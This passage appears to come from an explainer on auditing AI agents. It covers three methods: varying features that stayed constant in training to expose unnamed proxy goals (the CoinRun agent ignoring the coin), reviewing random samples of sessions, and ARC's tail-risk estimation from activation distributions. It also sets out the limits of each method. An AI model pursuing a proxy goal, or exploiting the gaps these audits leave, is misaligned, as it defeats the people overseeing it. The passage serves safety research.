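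Knowing how an agent was trained would help an auditor detect proxies that nobody has named. The auditor can vary features that stayed constant during training and check whether the agent still achieves the intended goal, without guessing in advance what it might pursue instead. Someone who moved objects around at random in CoinRun would have found that the agent ignored the coin, even without knowing yet that it was heading right. This method still misses proxies that depend on features nobody thinks to vary.

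Auditors could cover some of those by reviewing a random sample of real sessions closely enough to catch every failure. If one session in a thousand is distinguishing and users report one failure in a thousand, a 95% chance of at least one report requires 3 million uses. Such reviewers would need only 3,000 sessions for the same chance of catching a failure. Because they draw the sessions at random, their calculation holds even if customers' uses are not independent. However, users would have to let strangers read their sessions, and the review would not cover situations that have yet to arise.

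For those situations, researchers would need to estimate the chance of a failure without first finding an input that causes one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes doing this by modelling how a network's internal activations are distributed, layer by layer. For example, if a catastrophic action required 20 independent features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. In the group's experiments so far, such methods have not beaten more conventional sampling. The proposed methods also require an automatic detector for catastrophic actions, which the group does not yet know how to build.
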